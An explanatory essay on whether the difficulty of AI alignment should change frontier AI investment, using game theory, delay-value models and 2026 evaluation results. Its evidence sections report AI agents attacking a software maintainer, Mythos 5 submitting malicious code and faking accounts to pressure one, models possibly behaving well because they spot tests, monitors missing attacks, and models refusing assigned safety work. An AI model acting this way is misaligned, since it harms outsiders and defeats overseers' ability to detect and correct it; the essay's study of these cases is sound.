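# Whether the difficulty of alignment should change investment in frontier AI by states or labs

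## The decision and the basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many people who build these systems expect them to be followed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and then by superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and "hard" can mean several things.

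People who believe that alignment is hard draw opposite conclusions about investment. Some think states and companies should invest less in making AI more capable, because each advance brings us closer to a system that nobody can control. Others think a careful developer should invest more. They reason that somebody will build more capable AI anyway, and that if a careless developer would probably fail to align it, it matters a great deal that a careful one builds it first.

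Both camps start from the same belief about the technology but disagree about what rivals will do and what a developer gains by being ahead. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they don't think any opponent is.

### What a state or a company decides

A state or company has to decide how much to put into capability investment, which is the money, computing power and talent used to make AI systems more capable. It also has to decide how fast to move relative to its rivals and how to divide its resources between capability and safety work. Safety work is the research, testing and precautions meant to lower the chance that a system fails dangerously.

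Total spending, speed and position relative to rivals can change separately. A company can double its spending and still lose ground to a rival that triples its own. It can also go faster on an unchanged budget by moving engineers and chips from testing to training. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, includes that option in its model. In the model, a country can always speed up by taking resources away from risk mitigation. So "alignment is hard, therefore invest less" combines several claims. Hard alignment is a fairly direct reason to do more safety work, but it takes further argument to show that a state or lab should spend less in total or let a rival pull ahead.

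Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that five US companies expect to spend as much as $828 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods in 2026, compared with roughly $1 trillion for US defence. The total consists of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The first four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Direct government spending is much smaller. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, reports that the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing in fiscal 2027. None of these figures isolates frontier AI. Amazon (2026) attributes the recent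 rise in its spending primarily to AI, but about a third of its third-quarter total went outside its cloud business, and cloud computers serve ordinary customers as well as AI developers. Capital spending also omits some of the cost of frontier AI, such as researchers' salaries.

Racing means setting one's pace mainly to be first, at the expense of precautions. Restraint means choosing, alone or by agreement, to build less capable AI than one could. Observers disagree about which term fits current AI development. Abraham and colleagues open by stating that technology companies are racing to AGI, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing in the same year, did not think that a race to AGI was under way. High spending alone doesn't show that companies are racing, since ordinary commercial demand would explain much of it. Amazon told investors that it expects its cloud business to grow by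 more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028, and Fitzgerald, who keeps a tally, counted no mentions of superintelligence in the quarter's remarks from either Amazon or Google. That is weak evidence, because companies tell investors what investors want to hear about. Political leaders talk about a race much more openly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's line that whoever wins AI wins.

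### Why a failure of alignment could harm everyone

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust a vast set of internal numbers until the system's outputs score well on some measure, which is a stand-in for what the developers want. Suppose a company trains a system to write financial reports and rewards the reports that its reviewers approve. The reviewers will approve accurate reports, but also convincing ones, and where they cannot check the facts, training does not favour accuracy over persuasion. With a weak system this is a nuisance, because somebody catches the error and the company retrains the system.

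The problem gets worse when the system is more capable than the people checking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual argument. A developer may unintentionally produce a system whose goals conflict with human values. Because power and resources are useful for almost any goal, the system may learn to seek them, and it may resist correction. If it is also more capable than the humans trying to stop it, it could disempower humanity. Every step of the argument has critics, and many misaligned systems would only irritate their users. But the argument does not depend on anyone having bad intentions or on the developer's country.

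Alignment matters for strategy because a state could win the race and still lose control of its own system, which would then take the state's place at the top of the international order. Rendall and colleagues note that earlier arms races carried two dangers, that a rival would overtake you and that the competition would start a war. They regard losing control of the technology itself as a new danger. A shared catastrophe is a failure that harms everyone, whoever built the system.

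Alignment in this sense doesn't guarantee good results either. An aligned system does what its developers or users intend, and they may intend something terrible. A hostile state with a perfectly aligned system would be a serious danger to everyone else if the system gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. Most people in this debate fear both that a rival will succeed in building such a system, which is a reason to hurry, and that someone will fail to align theirs, which is a reason to slow down, but they differ in how much weight they give each fear.

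### Payoff tables and two games

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its basic tool is the payoff table, which lists what each side gets from every combination of choices. For example, two companies might each have to release a product in June or September. If they choose the same month, they compete for attention and both do badly. If they choose different months, the company that releases in June does better. The numbers here are invented, and company A's payoff is listed first.

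| | B releases in June | B releases in September |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases in June** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **A releases in September** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A's best response is the choice that gives A the highest payoff, given what B does. If B picks June, A gets 1 from June and 2 from September, so A's best response is September. If B picks September, A's best response is June. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each side is playing its best response to the other, so neither can gain by changing its choice alone. This game has two, one with A in June and B in September and one the other way round. A prefers the first and B the second, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which one they will reach. An equilibrium also isn't necessarily good for the players.

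Two games come up constantly in arguments about AI. In both, each side chooses between restraint and racing.

| | Prisoner's dilemma (A, B) | Stag hunt (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A shows restraint, B races | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| A races, B shows restraint | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects interrogated separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if both kept silent. The numbers in the table come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to represent the case for racing before attacking it. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, so racing is a dominant choice, meaning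 one that does at least as well as the alternative in every case and better in some. The same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help much, because each side would gain by breaking it.

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare. The version in the table is an illustration that subtracts 2 from both sides' payoffs in every outcome where anyone races. The 2 represents the damage a shared catastrophe might do, weighted by its probability. In a similar model by Abraham and colleagues, both countries suffer the same loss whenever at least one of them accelerates. When that loss is large enough, the result is a game of this kind, which they call a coordination game.

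The subtraction changes A's reasoning. If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing, so A should hold back too. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −2 by holding back, so A should still race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both Nash equilibria, and mutual restraint is better for both sides, but distrust can prevent it. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, and racing is worth 2*p*. Restraint is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A could therefore prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and still race because it thinks there is only a 60% chance that B will hold back.

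A smaller subtraction, such as half a point, would have left the dilemma in place, because racing alone would still have a payoff of 3.5 against 3. So a belief about how dangerous AI is can change which game the players are in, and this is one way the difficulty of alignment could affect investment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, but the two-thirds threshold comes from treating the payoffs as real quantities.

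These tables also leave out a good deal. In their basic model, Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries choose once, at the same time and with the same information, and that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, which rules out an outcome where nobody builds it. Such a model can help assess pace and the split between speed and precaution, but it is little help in judging whether the world's total capability investment is too high.

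### Whose interest counts

Payoffs depend on whose interests are counted, and "should" in this debate shifts between a company's interest, a state's interest and the good of humanity. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion could earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a system early, but doing so would raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. On the company's books, the expected loss is 1% of its value, or $20 billion, so the early release is profitable. For a state of 340 million people, the same increase in risk means 3.4 million expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die). For humanity, it means about 80 million. The company's owners and staff would die too, and may care about that much more than the books suggest, but the accounts of a firm that answers to its shareholders leave out most of the harm.

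A state takes more of the harm into account than a company does, and it also cares which country wins, which humanity as a whole might not. For a government, domination by a rival may be nearly as bad as destruction. For humanity, how bad it is depends on how the winner would behave. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that a country should race out of self-interest from the claim that it morally ought to race. The first needs only the premise that losing would be terrible for that country. The second needs the stronger premise that the country's victory would be much better for the world, for example because a liberal democracy is less likely to abuse a decisive strategic advantage.

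States and companies are also hard to separate in practice. Abraham and colleagues treat each country as a single player that directs its firms, a convenient assumption, but in the United States private firms pay for most of the computing power. A government that wanted to change the pace would have to rely largely on rules, contracts and export controls, because its own AI budget is a small part of the total.

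Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not justified even by national self-interest, and that the same arguments undermine the moral case for it. The second claim does not follow automatically from the first. A state could knowingly act against its own interest to keep a much worse regime from dominating everyone. Anyone who believed the state faced that choice would have a moral reason to race, even if racing was bad for the state itself.

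## What it means for alignment to be hard

The stag hunt table reduces the danger of AI to a single number, which isn't enough to choose a pace. People who call alignment hard may mean any of five quantities, and two people can agree on one while disagreeing completely about another.

### Five quantities under one name

Failure risk is the probability that a system built at a given time, with given precautions, is misaligned and causes a catastrophe. People who quote a percentage usually mean this probability. Suppose Ana and Ben advise the same government, and both report that alignment is hard. Ana thinks the failure risk at the present pace of development is 60%. Ben thinks it is 10%, but he still calls alignment hard because nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. The government now knows how worried they are, but not what either of them thinks a slower pace would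 achieve.

The safety tax is the extra time or money a developer needs to make a system safe. Ana may think that a safe system takes three years longer to build than an unsafe one. Ben may think that six weeks of extra testing would be enough, but that no company will accept that delay when a rival is a month behind. A law that forced every company to spend the six weeks would solve Ben's problem but do little to solve Ana's.

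The safety learning rate is how quickly failure risk falls with each further year of safety work. Suppose both advisers put today's risk at 50%, but Ana thinks another year of work would bring it down to 25%, and Ben thinks it would bring it down to 49%. Although they agree on today's risk, Ana should value the extra year 25 times as highly as Ben does.

Ana and Ben may also disagree about whether failures will show before they are catastrophic. Small failures do happen. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, cites a case in which a volunteer maintainer of a software library rejected an autonomous AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. If Ana expects failures to grow gradually from there, she can support further building as long as someone is ready to stop. Ben may expect a dangerous system to behave well while humans can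 still correct it, in which case he shouldn't count on any warning.

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers were working on whether standard training could remove deception from a model. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a meeting at which Evan Hubinger proposed testing this by building a version of Claude with a secret goal. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, thought training might remove the deception, because naive deception is inefficient. Hubinger answered that such a result would be hard to interpret, since the team might not have tried hard enough to produce deception. If training removes clumsy deception but leaves the skilled kind, the visible failures will disappear first.

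Finally, people who agree that alignment is hard may disagree about whether progress depends mainly on time, money or better models. If it takes slow experiments and careful thought, a delay helps. If it takes ten times as many researchers and chips, a government could fund them without slowing AI development. If researchers can't test their methods until more capable systems exist, pausing capability development would delay safety work too.

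Experts disagree about how hard alignment is partly because they mean different things by it. The forum post *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* notes that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop AGI research altogether, put the chance of doom above 90%. Other researchers who have studied the problem for years, such as Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, put it much lower. The post attributes part of the gap to different ideas of what alignment has to achieve. Giving a machine the values of all humanity is far harder than getting it to follow instructions and accept correction.

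Another part of the gap comes from different expectations of how people will behave. Optimists tend to picture a competent team with a sensible plan, while the institute's leaders expect rivalry, haste and cut corners, and so would expect a good chance of failure even if the technical problem were fairly easy. Someone who holds that view has a reason to slow down even if the science isn't difficult. One commenter under the post objects to treating the probability of doom as the main guide to policy. A person could be very pessimistic and still think government involvement would make things worse, or be only moderately worried and think ending the race would cut the risk further.

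### What one more year is worth

When a state or lab decides how fast to develop AI, it is choosing between the risk of failure at one pace and the risk at another, so its decision should depend on the difference between those risks. If the risk is 90% and a year of extra work leaves it at 90%, the delay doesn't reduce the risk, although everyone gets to live through that year. If the risk is 5% and the year lowers it to 1%, the reason to wait is stronger even though the technology is less dangerous, because a reduction of 4 percentage points saves about 320 million lives in expectation.

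Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a curve that makes this easy to calculate:

chance of success = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Here τ (tau) is the number of years of safety work before the developer deploys its system, λ (lambda) is the safety learning rate, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The remaining probability, e^(−λτ), is the failure risk, which shrinks by the same proportion with each year of safety work. If λ is 0.5, each year removes about 39% of the remaining risk. The learning rates in this table are illustrative.

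| Safety learning rate (λ) | Success after 2 years | Success after 3 years | Gain from the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.995% | 99.99997% | 0.005 points |
| 0.5 | 63% | 78% | 14 points |
| 0.02 | 4% | 6% | 2 points |

A short delay is worth most when alignment is moderately hard. If λ is 5, two years of work remove nearly all the risk of failure, so a third adds almost nothing. If λ is 0.02, most of the risk remains after two years, but another year removes hardly any of it. A third year adds most when λ is about 0.4, raising the chance of success by 15 percentage points from 56%.

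The third year is also worth 2 percentage points at a λ of 1.9, where two years of work give a 98% chance of success. So on this curve, someone almost sure of success and someone almost sure of failure could both be right to put the same value on an extra year. A person's estimate of the risk of failure therefore doesn't settle how much they should care about a short delay.

A long delay can help more. At a λ of 0.02, ten more years would add 17 percentage points to the chance of success, though reaching a 50% chance would take about 35 years in all. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard can therefore, without contradiction, dismiss a six-month pause as useless and support a ban lasting decades. How long a developer should ideally wait also depends on the downsides of waiting.

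Because nobody knows λ, the value of a delay should be calculated by averaging the gains at each possible rate, not by taking the gain at the average rate. Suppose a minister gives each of the three rates in the table a one-third chance. The average gain from a third year is then about 5.5 points, most of which comes from the one-in-three chance that the difficulty is middling. At the average rate of 1.84, a third year adds only about 2 points. A minister who is unsure how hard alignment is should usually value a short delay more than the average difficulty would suggest.

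### Where the curve misleads

Tan chose the curve to represent diminishing returns in a model of a race, and several of its features are debatable assumptions about alignment. It starts at zero, so a developer who does no safety work is almost certain to fail. Many optimists would reject that. If there is a 70% chance that ordinary training would produce an aligned system anyway, the curve applies only to the other 30%, and the 14-point gain in the table falls to about 4. The curve also approaches certain success if the developer waits long enough. If there is a 50% chance that the problem has no solution, every gain halves, and no amount of waiting would raise the chance of success above 50%.

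The curve is also steepest at the start, whereas a lot of research produces nothing for years and then succeeds. If alignment needs a theory that takes a decade to work out, each of the first nine years would seem to add nothing to the chance of success, and the tenth would seem to add a great deal. A developer who judged each year separately would never begin, even though the tenth year's success would depend on the other nine.

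Tan also assumes that learning increases with waiting. In practice, a company can postpone a launch because it is short of electricity, give its safety staff nothing new to do, and learn nothing. It can also hire twice as many safety researchers and learn faster without waiting any longer, which would mean a higher λ. So the curve can't show whether to spend the next billion on safety work or on a delay. The curve also treats the alignment problem as fixed. If a lab spends its extra year training a much more capable system, it will have a different system to align in the third year than in the second, and failure risk could rise even while the researchers make real progress. The gains in the table apply to a developer who holds capability steady and keeps doing safety work, which is much more demanding than postponing a release.

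The most important omission from this curve may be feedback. The curve describes a developer that chooses a launch date without finding out whether its safety work has succeeded. A developer with a reliable test would keep working until the system passed, and the risk would then depend much more on the quality of the test than on the launch date.

Tan doubts that even visible disasters would slow a race, because a disaster short of extinction leaves the winner's prize intact. The paper's formulas allow for exceptions. If the loser gets nothing, going first is worthwhile whenever the prize multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the cost of the investment. A disaster that halved developers' estimate of their chance of success would halve that product. If the prize is world domination, the product might still be many times the cost, and Tan's conclusion stands. With a smaller prize, the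 disaster could make a developer wait.

### How people have graded and estimated the difficulty

*Core Views on AI Safety* (Anthropic, 2023) describes three scenarios for how hard alignment could be. In the optimistic one, techniques that already existed, such as training on human feedback, are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic said it would then try to prove this and raise the alarm.

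The scenarios correspond roughly to a high, a middling and a near-zero safety learning rate, so they are more useful for deciding on pace than a single probability of doom. But the scale doesn't distinguish between work that takes time and work that takes money. Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic world could look like an optimistic one until very capable systems existed. If so, good behaviour in today's models would be weak evidence about which scenario we are in.

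The best-known estimate comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents asked whether AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment gave a median answer of 5%. Others were asked whether this would happen because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, which includes it, so the change of wording was enough to double the median answer.

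These figures are good evidence that serious concern about AI is common among people who work on it, but poor evidence about pace. The respondents answered in 2023, before any of today's models existed, and their estimates of failure risk are little help in judging how far another year of safety work would reduce that risk.

### The evidence of 2026

Some of this year's evidence is encouraging. Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations, that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents happened with earlier internal versions. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four older frontier models would sabotage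 safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, although two of the models often refused to do the work.

The Mythos Preview report also shows why better behaviour doesn't necessarily lower risk. The model was more capable than its predecessors and better at getting round restrictions, and people used it with less supervision. If the rate of serious misconduct per task halves while the number of unsupervised tasks grows tenfold, there will be five times as many incidents. Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think they were dangerous at this level of capability, but it called the standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models". A slower pace might well reduce this kind of difficulty, because checking one's own work requires time more than new science.

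In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

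In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four additions, the model, when asked directly, usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the notes also included a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

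One of the main reasons for optimism about alignment is that language models turned out to understand human values rather well, although early theorists expected that explaining those values to a machine would be very hard. Mythos 5 could give the right answer when someone asked, so it did not go wrong for lack of understanding. It is harder to make a system act on the answers it can give, especially in the middle of a long and difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which rewards finishing the task is responsible, though they describe their evidence as indirect.

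They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. The rate was 1% for its successor Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

Mythos 5 existed by June and the institute published its results in late October, so the fall from 60% to 1% took about five months at most. If these rates were failure risk, that fall would imply a λ of nearly 10 on Tan's curve, twice the easiest case in the table, and the OpenAI figures would imply a negative λ. Neither number is believable as a measure of how hard alignment is, and Järviniemi and colleagues give good reasons for caution about both trends. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test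 in only 2% of runs, whereas the newer Claude models suspected this much more often and may have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would misbehave if it believed the situation was real.

The reasons that Mythos 5, the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. A more capable model with the same dispositions would overcome more of these obstacles, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from each OpenAI model to the next. If they are right, failure risk can grow with capability even when alignment does not get worse. Tan's curve leaves out this effect.

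The developers' own checks missed a lot, and this looks like the worst part of the 2026 evidence. In its launch assessment, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. But in the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5 delivered malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Part of that gap may reflect ability, and Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue. However, Anthropic found a similar gap when it replayed the July incident. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. After earlier incidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic called the behaviour more serious than anything in the assessments it had published with its models.

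Monitoring has similar weaknesses. Järviniemi and colleagues relay Anthropic's conclusion that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's written reasoning made the attack look legitimate. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* covers another case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's machine in January and Anthropic discovered it only months later. The company replies that many of these behaviours have changed considerably as its training has evolved. The later test results are consistent with that, but also with models having become better at spotting tests. Until someone can distinguish these explanations, nobody can estimate the safety learning rate with much confidence, and this uncertainty grows as models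 become more aware of evaluation.

All of these results come from cybersecurity exercises, and cheating at hacking doesn't mean that a model is trying to take over the world. The results do show that investigators who look for failures can still see them at the present level of capability. Employees who work with stronger, unreleased models are less sure that this will last. Axios reported in November, citing more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can safely release their most capable systems. Their two main worries, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, are that rewarding models for passing tests during training can teach them to game the tests, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes a researcher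 who told Axios that models smarter than their makers would "be able to trick us successfully".

Anonymous sources who choose to speak to a journalist may be more worried than their colleagues, and outsiders can't check what they saw. Still, they know the newest systems better than anyone else. Some of them think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. They could agree on the current risk of failure and still disagree in this way, because they may differ over how much further work would achieve.

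Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would slow releases, but not necessarily the growth of capability. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The lab may learn something about alignment if it spends the extra time testing the model, but using the model to build a stronger one could leave it with a harder alignment problem by the end of the year.

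## How fast a developer without rivals should build

Suppose one developer controls all of frontier AI and nobody can overtake it. It might be a joint project of every government, or a company whose competitors have given up. This developer can wait as long as it likes, so its best pace depends only on what it loses by waiting and how much safer its system becomes in the meantime. Real developers have rivals who would not wait, but leaving rivals out makes it easier to work out how the difficulty of alignment alone should affect the pace.

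### The best delay

Let V be the benefit of launching an aligned system and D the harm if a misaligned one causes a catastrophe, both measured against never building it. The developer also prefers results sooner, and discounts the future at a rate of ρ (rho) a year. If it launches after τ years of safety work, the success curve that Tan uses gives the plan an expected value of

e^(−ρτ) × [V(1 − e^(−λτ)) − D·e^(−λτ)]

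Another year of waiting turns some failures into successes. Each of those is worth V + D, because the developer gains the benefit and also avoids the harm. But another year postpones whatever the launch is worth, at a cost of ρ times that amount. The best moment to launch comes when the two balance:

λ(V + D)e^(−λτ) = ρ[V − (V + D)e^(−λτ)]

Solving for τ gives the best delay, where ln is the natural logarithm:

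τ* = (1/λ) · ln[(1 + D/V)(λ + ρ)/ρ]

The table uses illustrative values of D = 9V and ρ = 3%. With D = 9V, the developer would rather never build the system than launch it with a failure risk above 10%.

| Safety learning rate (λ) | Best delay | Failure risk at launch | Value of the plan today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 years | 0.06% | 95% of V |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 0.6% | 69% of V |
| 0.05 | 66 years | 4% | 9% of V |

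In this model, harder alignment always lengthens the best delay, even though a short delay achieves little when alignment is very hard. In the first few years, each year of work removes much more risk at a λ of 0.5 than at 0.05, but by the eleventh year the order has reversed. That year removes only 0.3 points of risk at 0.5, where almost none is left, but 3 points at 0.05, where about 60% remains. Work therefore stays worth doing for decades in the hard case. Waiting also sacrifices less in that case, because a launch that would probably fail has no expected benefit to postpone.

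The last column shows that if λ is 0.05, the whole enterprise is worth 9% of what an aligned system would be worth today. A developer that believed this would have little reason to pay for a frontier system now and leave it unused for six decades, unless it needed the system for safety work.

The best delay rises slowly with D, the severity of the catastrophe, because D enters through a logarithm. Raising D from 9V to 99V adds about six months to the best delay at a λ of 5, about five years at 0.5, and 46 years at 0.05. So people with very different values could agree on a pace if alignment turned out to be easy, but would find it much harder to agree if it didn't.

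The finding that harder alignment means a longer delay also depends on the starting risk, which was assumed to be 100%. If the starting risk is only 8%, the quantity inside the logarithm is multiplied by 0.08, and the best delay becomes one year at a λ of 5, five years at 0.5 and 15 years at 0.05. But it falls to six years at 0.01, and at 0.005 the developer should launch immediately. This developer will tolerate a risk of 10%, so it would already accept the risk of launching today, and if safety work is making almost no progress, waiting only postpones the launch. If the starting risk is above 10%, slower progress always means a longer wait.

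### Bostrom's patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, makes the best-known case for a short delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering an operation that might kill them sooner.

Bostrom counts only people alive today and, in the simplest version of the argument, only their years of life. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. An aligned superintelligence might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability *x* raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. In the terms used above, V is 1,360 years and D is 40, so D is about 0.03V instead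 of 9V. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait for safer systems, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the starting risk, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it (the equivalent of λ). Today's yearly death rate, m₀, is set at 1 in 40, and the rate after a successful launch, m₁, is set at 1 in 1,400. The formula has the same form as the earlier one, with ordinary death in place of impatience. These are some of the results.

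| Yearly fall in failure risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | 17 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(The original has 14.3 years where this table has 31. A reader who recomputed the numbers, replying under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, found the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

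The model yields long waits only when the starting risk is high and safety progress is slow but not negligible. Under this model, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction and that the risk falls by 1% a year should launch immediately. This conclusion, which many readers found monstrous, follows from D being tiny compared with V.

Bostrom also separates the date when AGI becomes possible from the date when someone deploys it, and generally advises reaching the first quickly and the second slowly. He assumes that safety work goes fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. In one scenario, AGI is five years away by default, and the risk falls at 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months and at 25% a year for the year after that. If the starting risk is 20% and the developer can bring AGI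 forward, its best plan is to build the system at once and then wait 1.3 years before deploying it. If the starting risk is 80%, the developer should not speed up, and should pause for three years after AGI arrives.

This would be a case for spending more on capability even where alignment is fairly hard. But it holds only if the burst of safety progress is real and the developer can keep a finished superintelligence for a year before launch without losing control of it. The model includes the risk of catastrophe only at launch, so it leaves out the risk of losing control during that year.

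### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of everyone alive. If an aligned superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay loses at most 62 million lives, and it saves at least that many on average if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points. Many arguments for slowing down leave out these deaths. But when the risk is high, a reduction of that size is fairly easy to achieve.

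The timing model makes delay harder to justify because it assumes that 1 in 40 people (2.5%) die each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom chose that rate to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but real deaths are concentrated at the end of life, so far fewer people will die in the next decade than a constant rate implies. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, replacing 2.5% with the actual death rate of 0.8% lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. The true best delay is a little shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

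How much people lose by waiting also depends on whether anything other than superintelligence could extend their lives. Bostrom's paper includes a case in which the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 this way. If AGI already exists, the best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 when the starting risk is 50%, and from 6.3 years to almost 25 when it is 95%. Several readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such life extension is. He replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait acceptable. Another reader doubted that everyone would get the treatments. If they reached only a rich minority, V would shrink for everybody else while D stayed the same.

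Discounting can shorten or lengthen the best delay. In the first formula, a higher discount rate shortens it because the developer is impatient for a fixed benefit. In Bostrom's model, a discount rate of 3% usually lengthens it, because most of the benefit consists of extra centuries of life, which discounting makes nearly worthless, while the danger of dying at launch is immediate. The highest risk worth taking in an all-or-nothing choice falls from 97% to about 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. The recommended delay can therefore depend mainly on how much people today should value being alive centuries from now.

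### Other catastrophes and future generations

A developer who waits is also exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other catastrophes in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these background dangers against the one-off danger of launching superintelligence. According to Bostrom's summary of the result, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly risk of another catastrophe.

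The first formula can express this if extinction counts as zero whatever causes it, so that D is zero, and ρ is the yearly chance of some other catastrophe that would destroy humanity's future. The model also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end those other risks.

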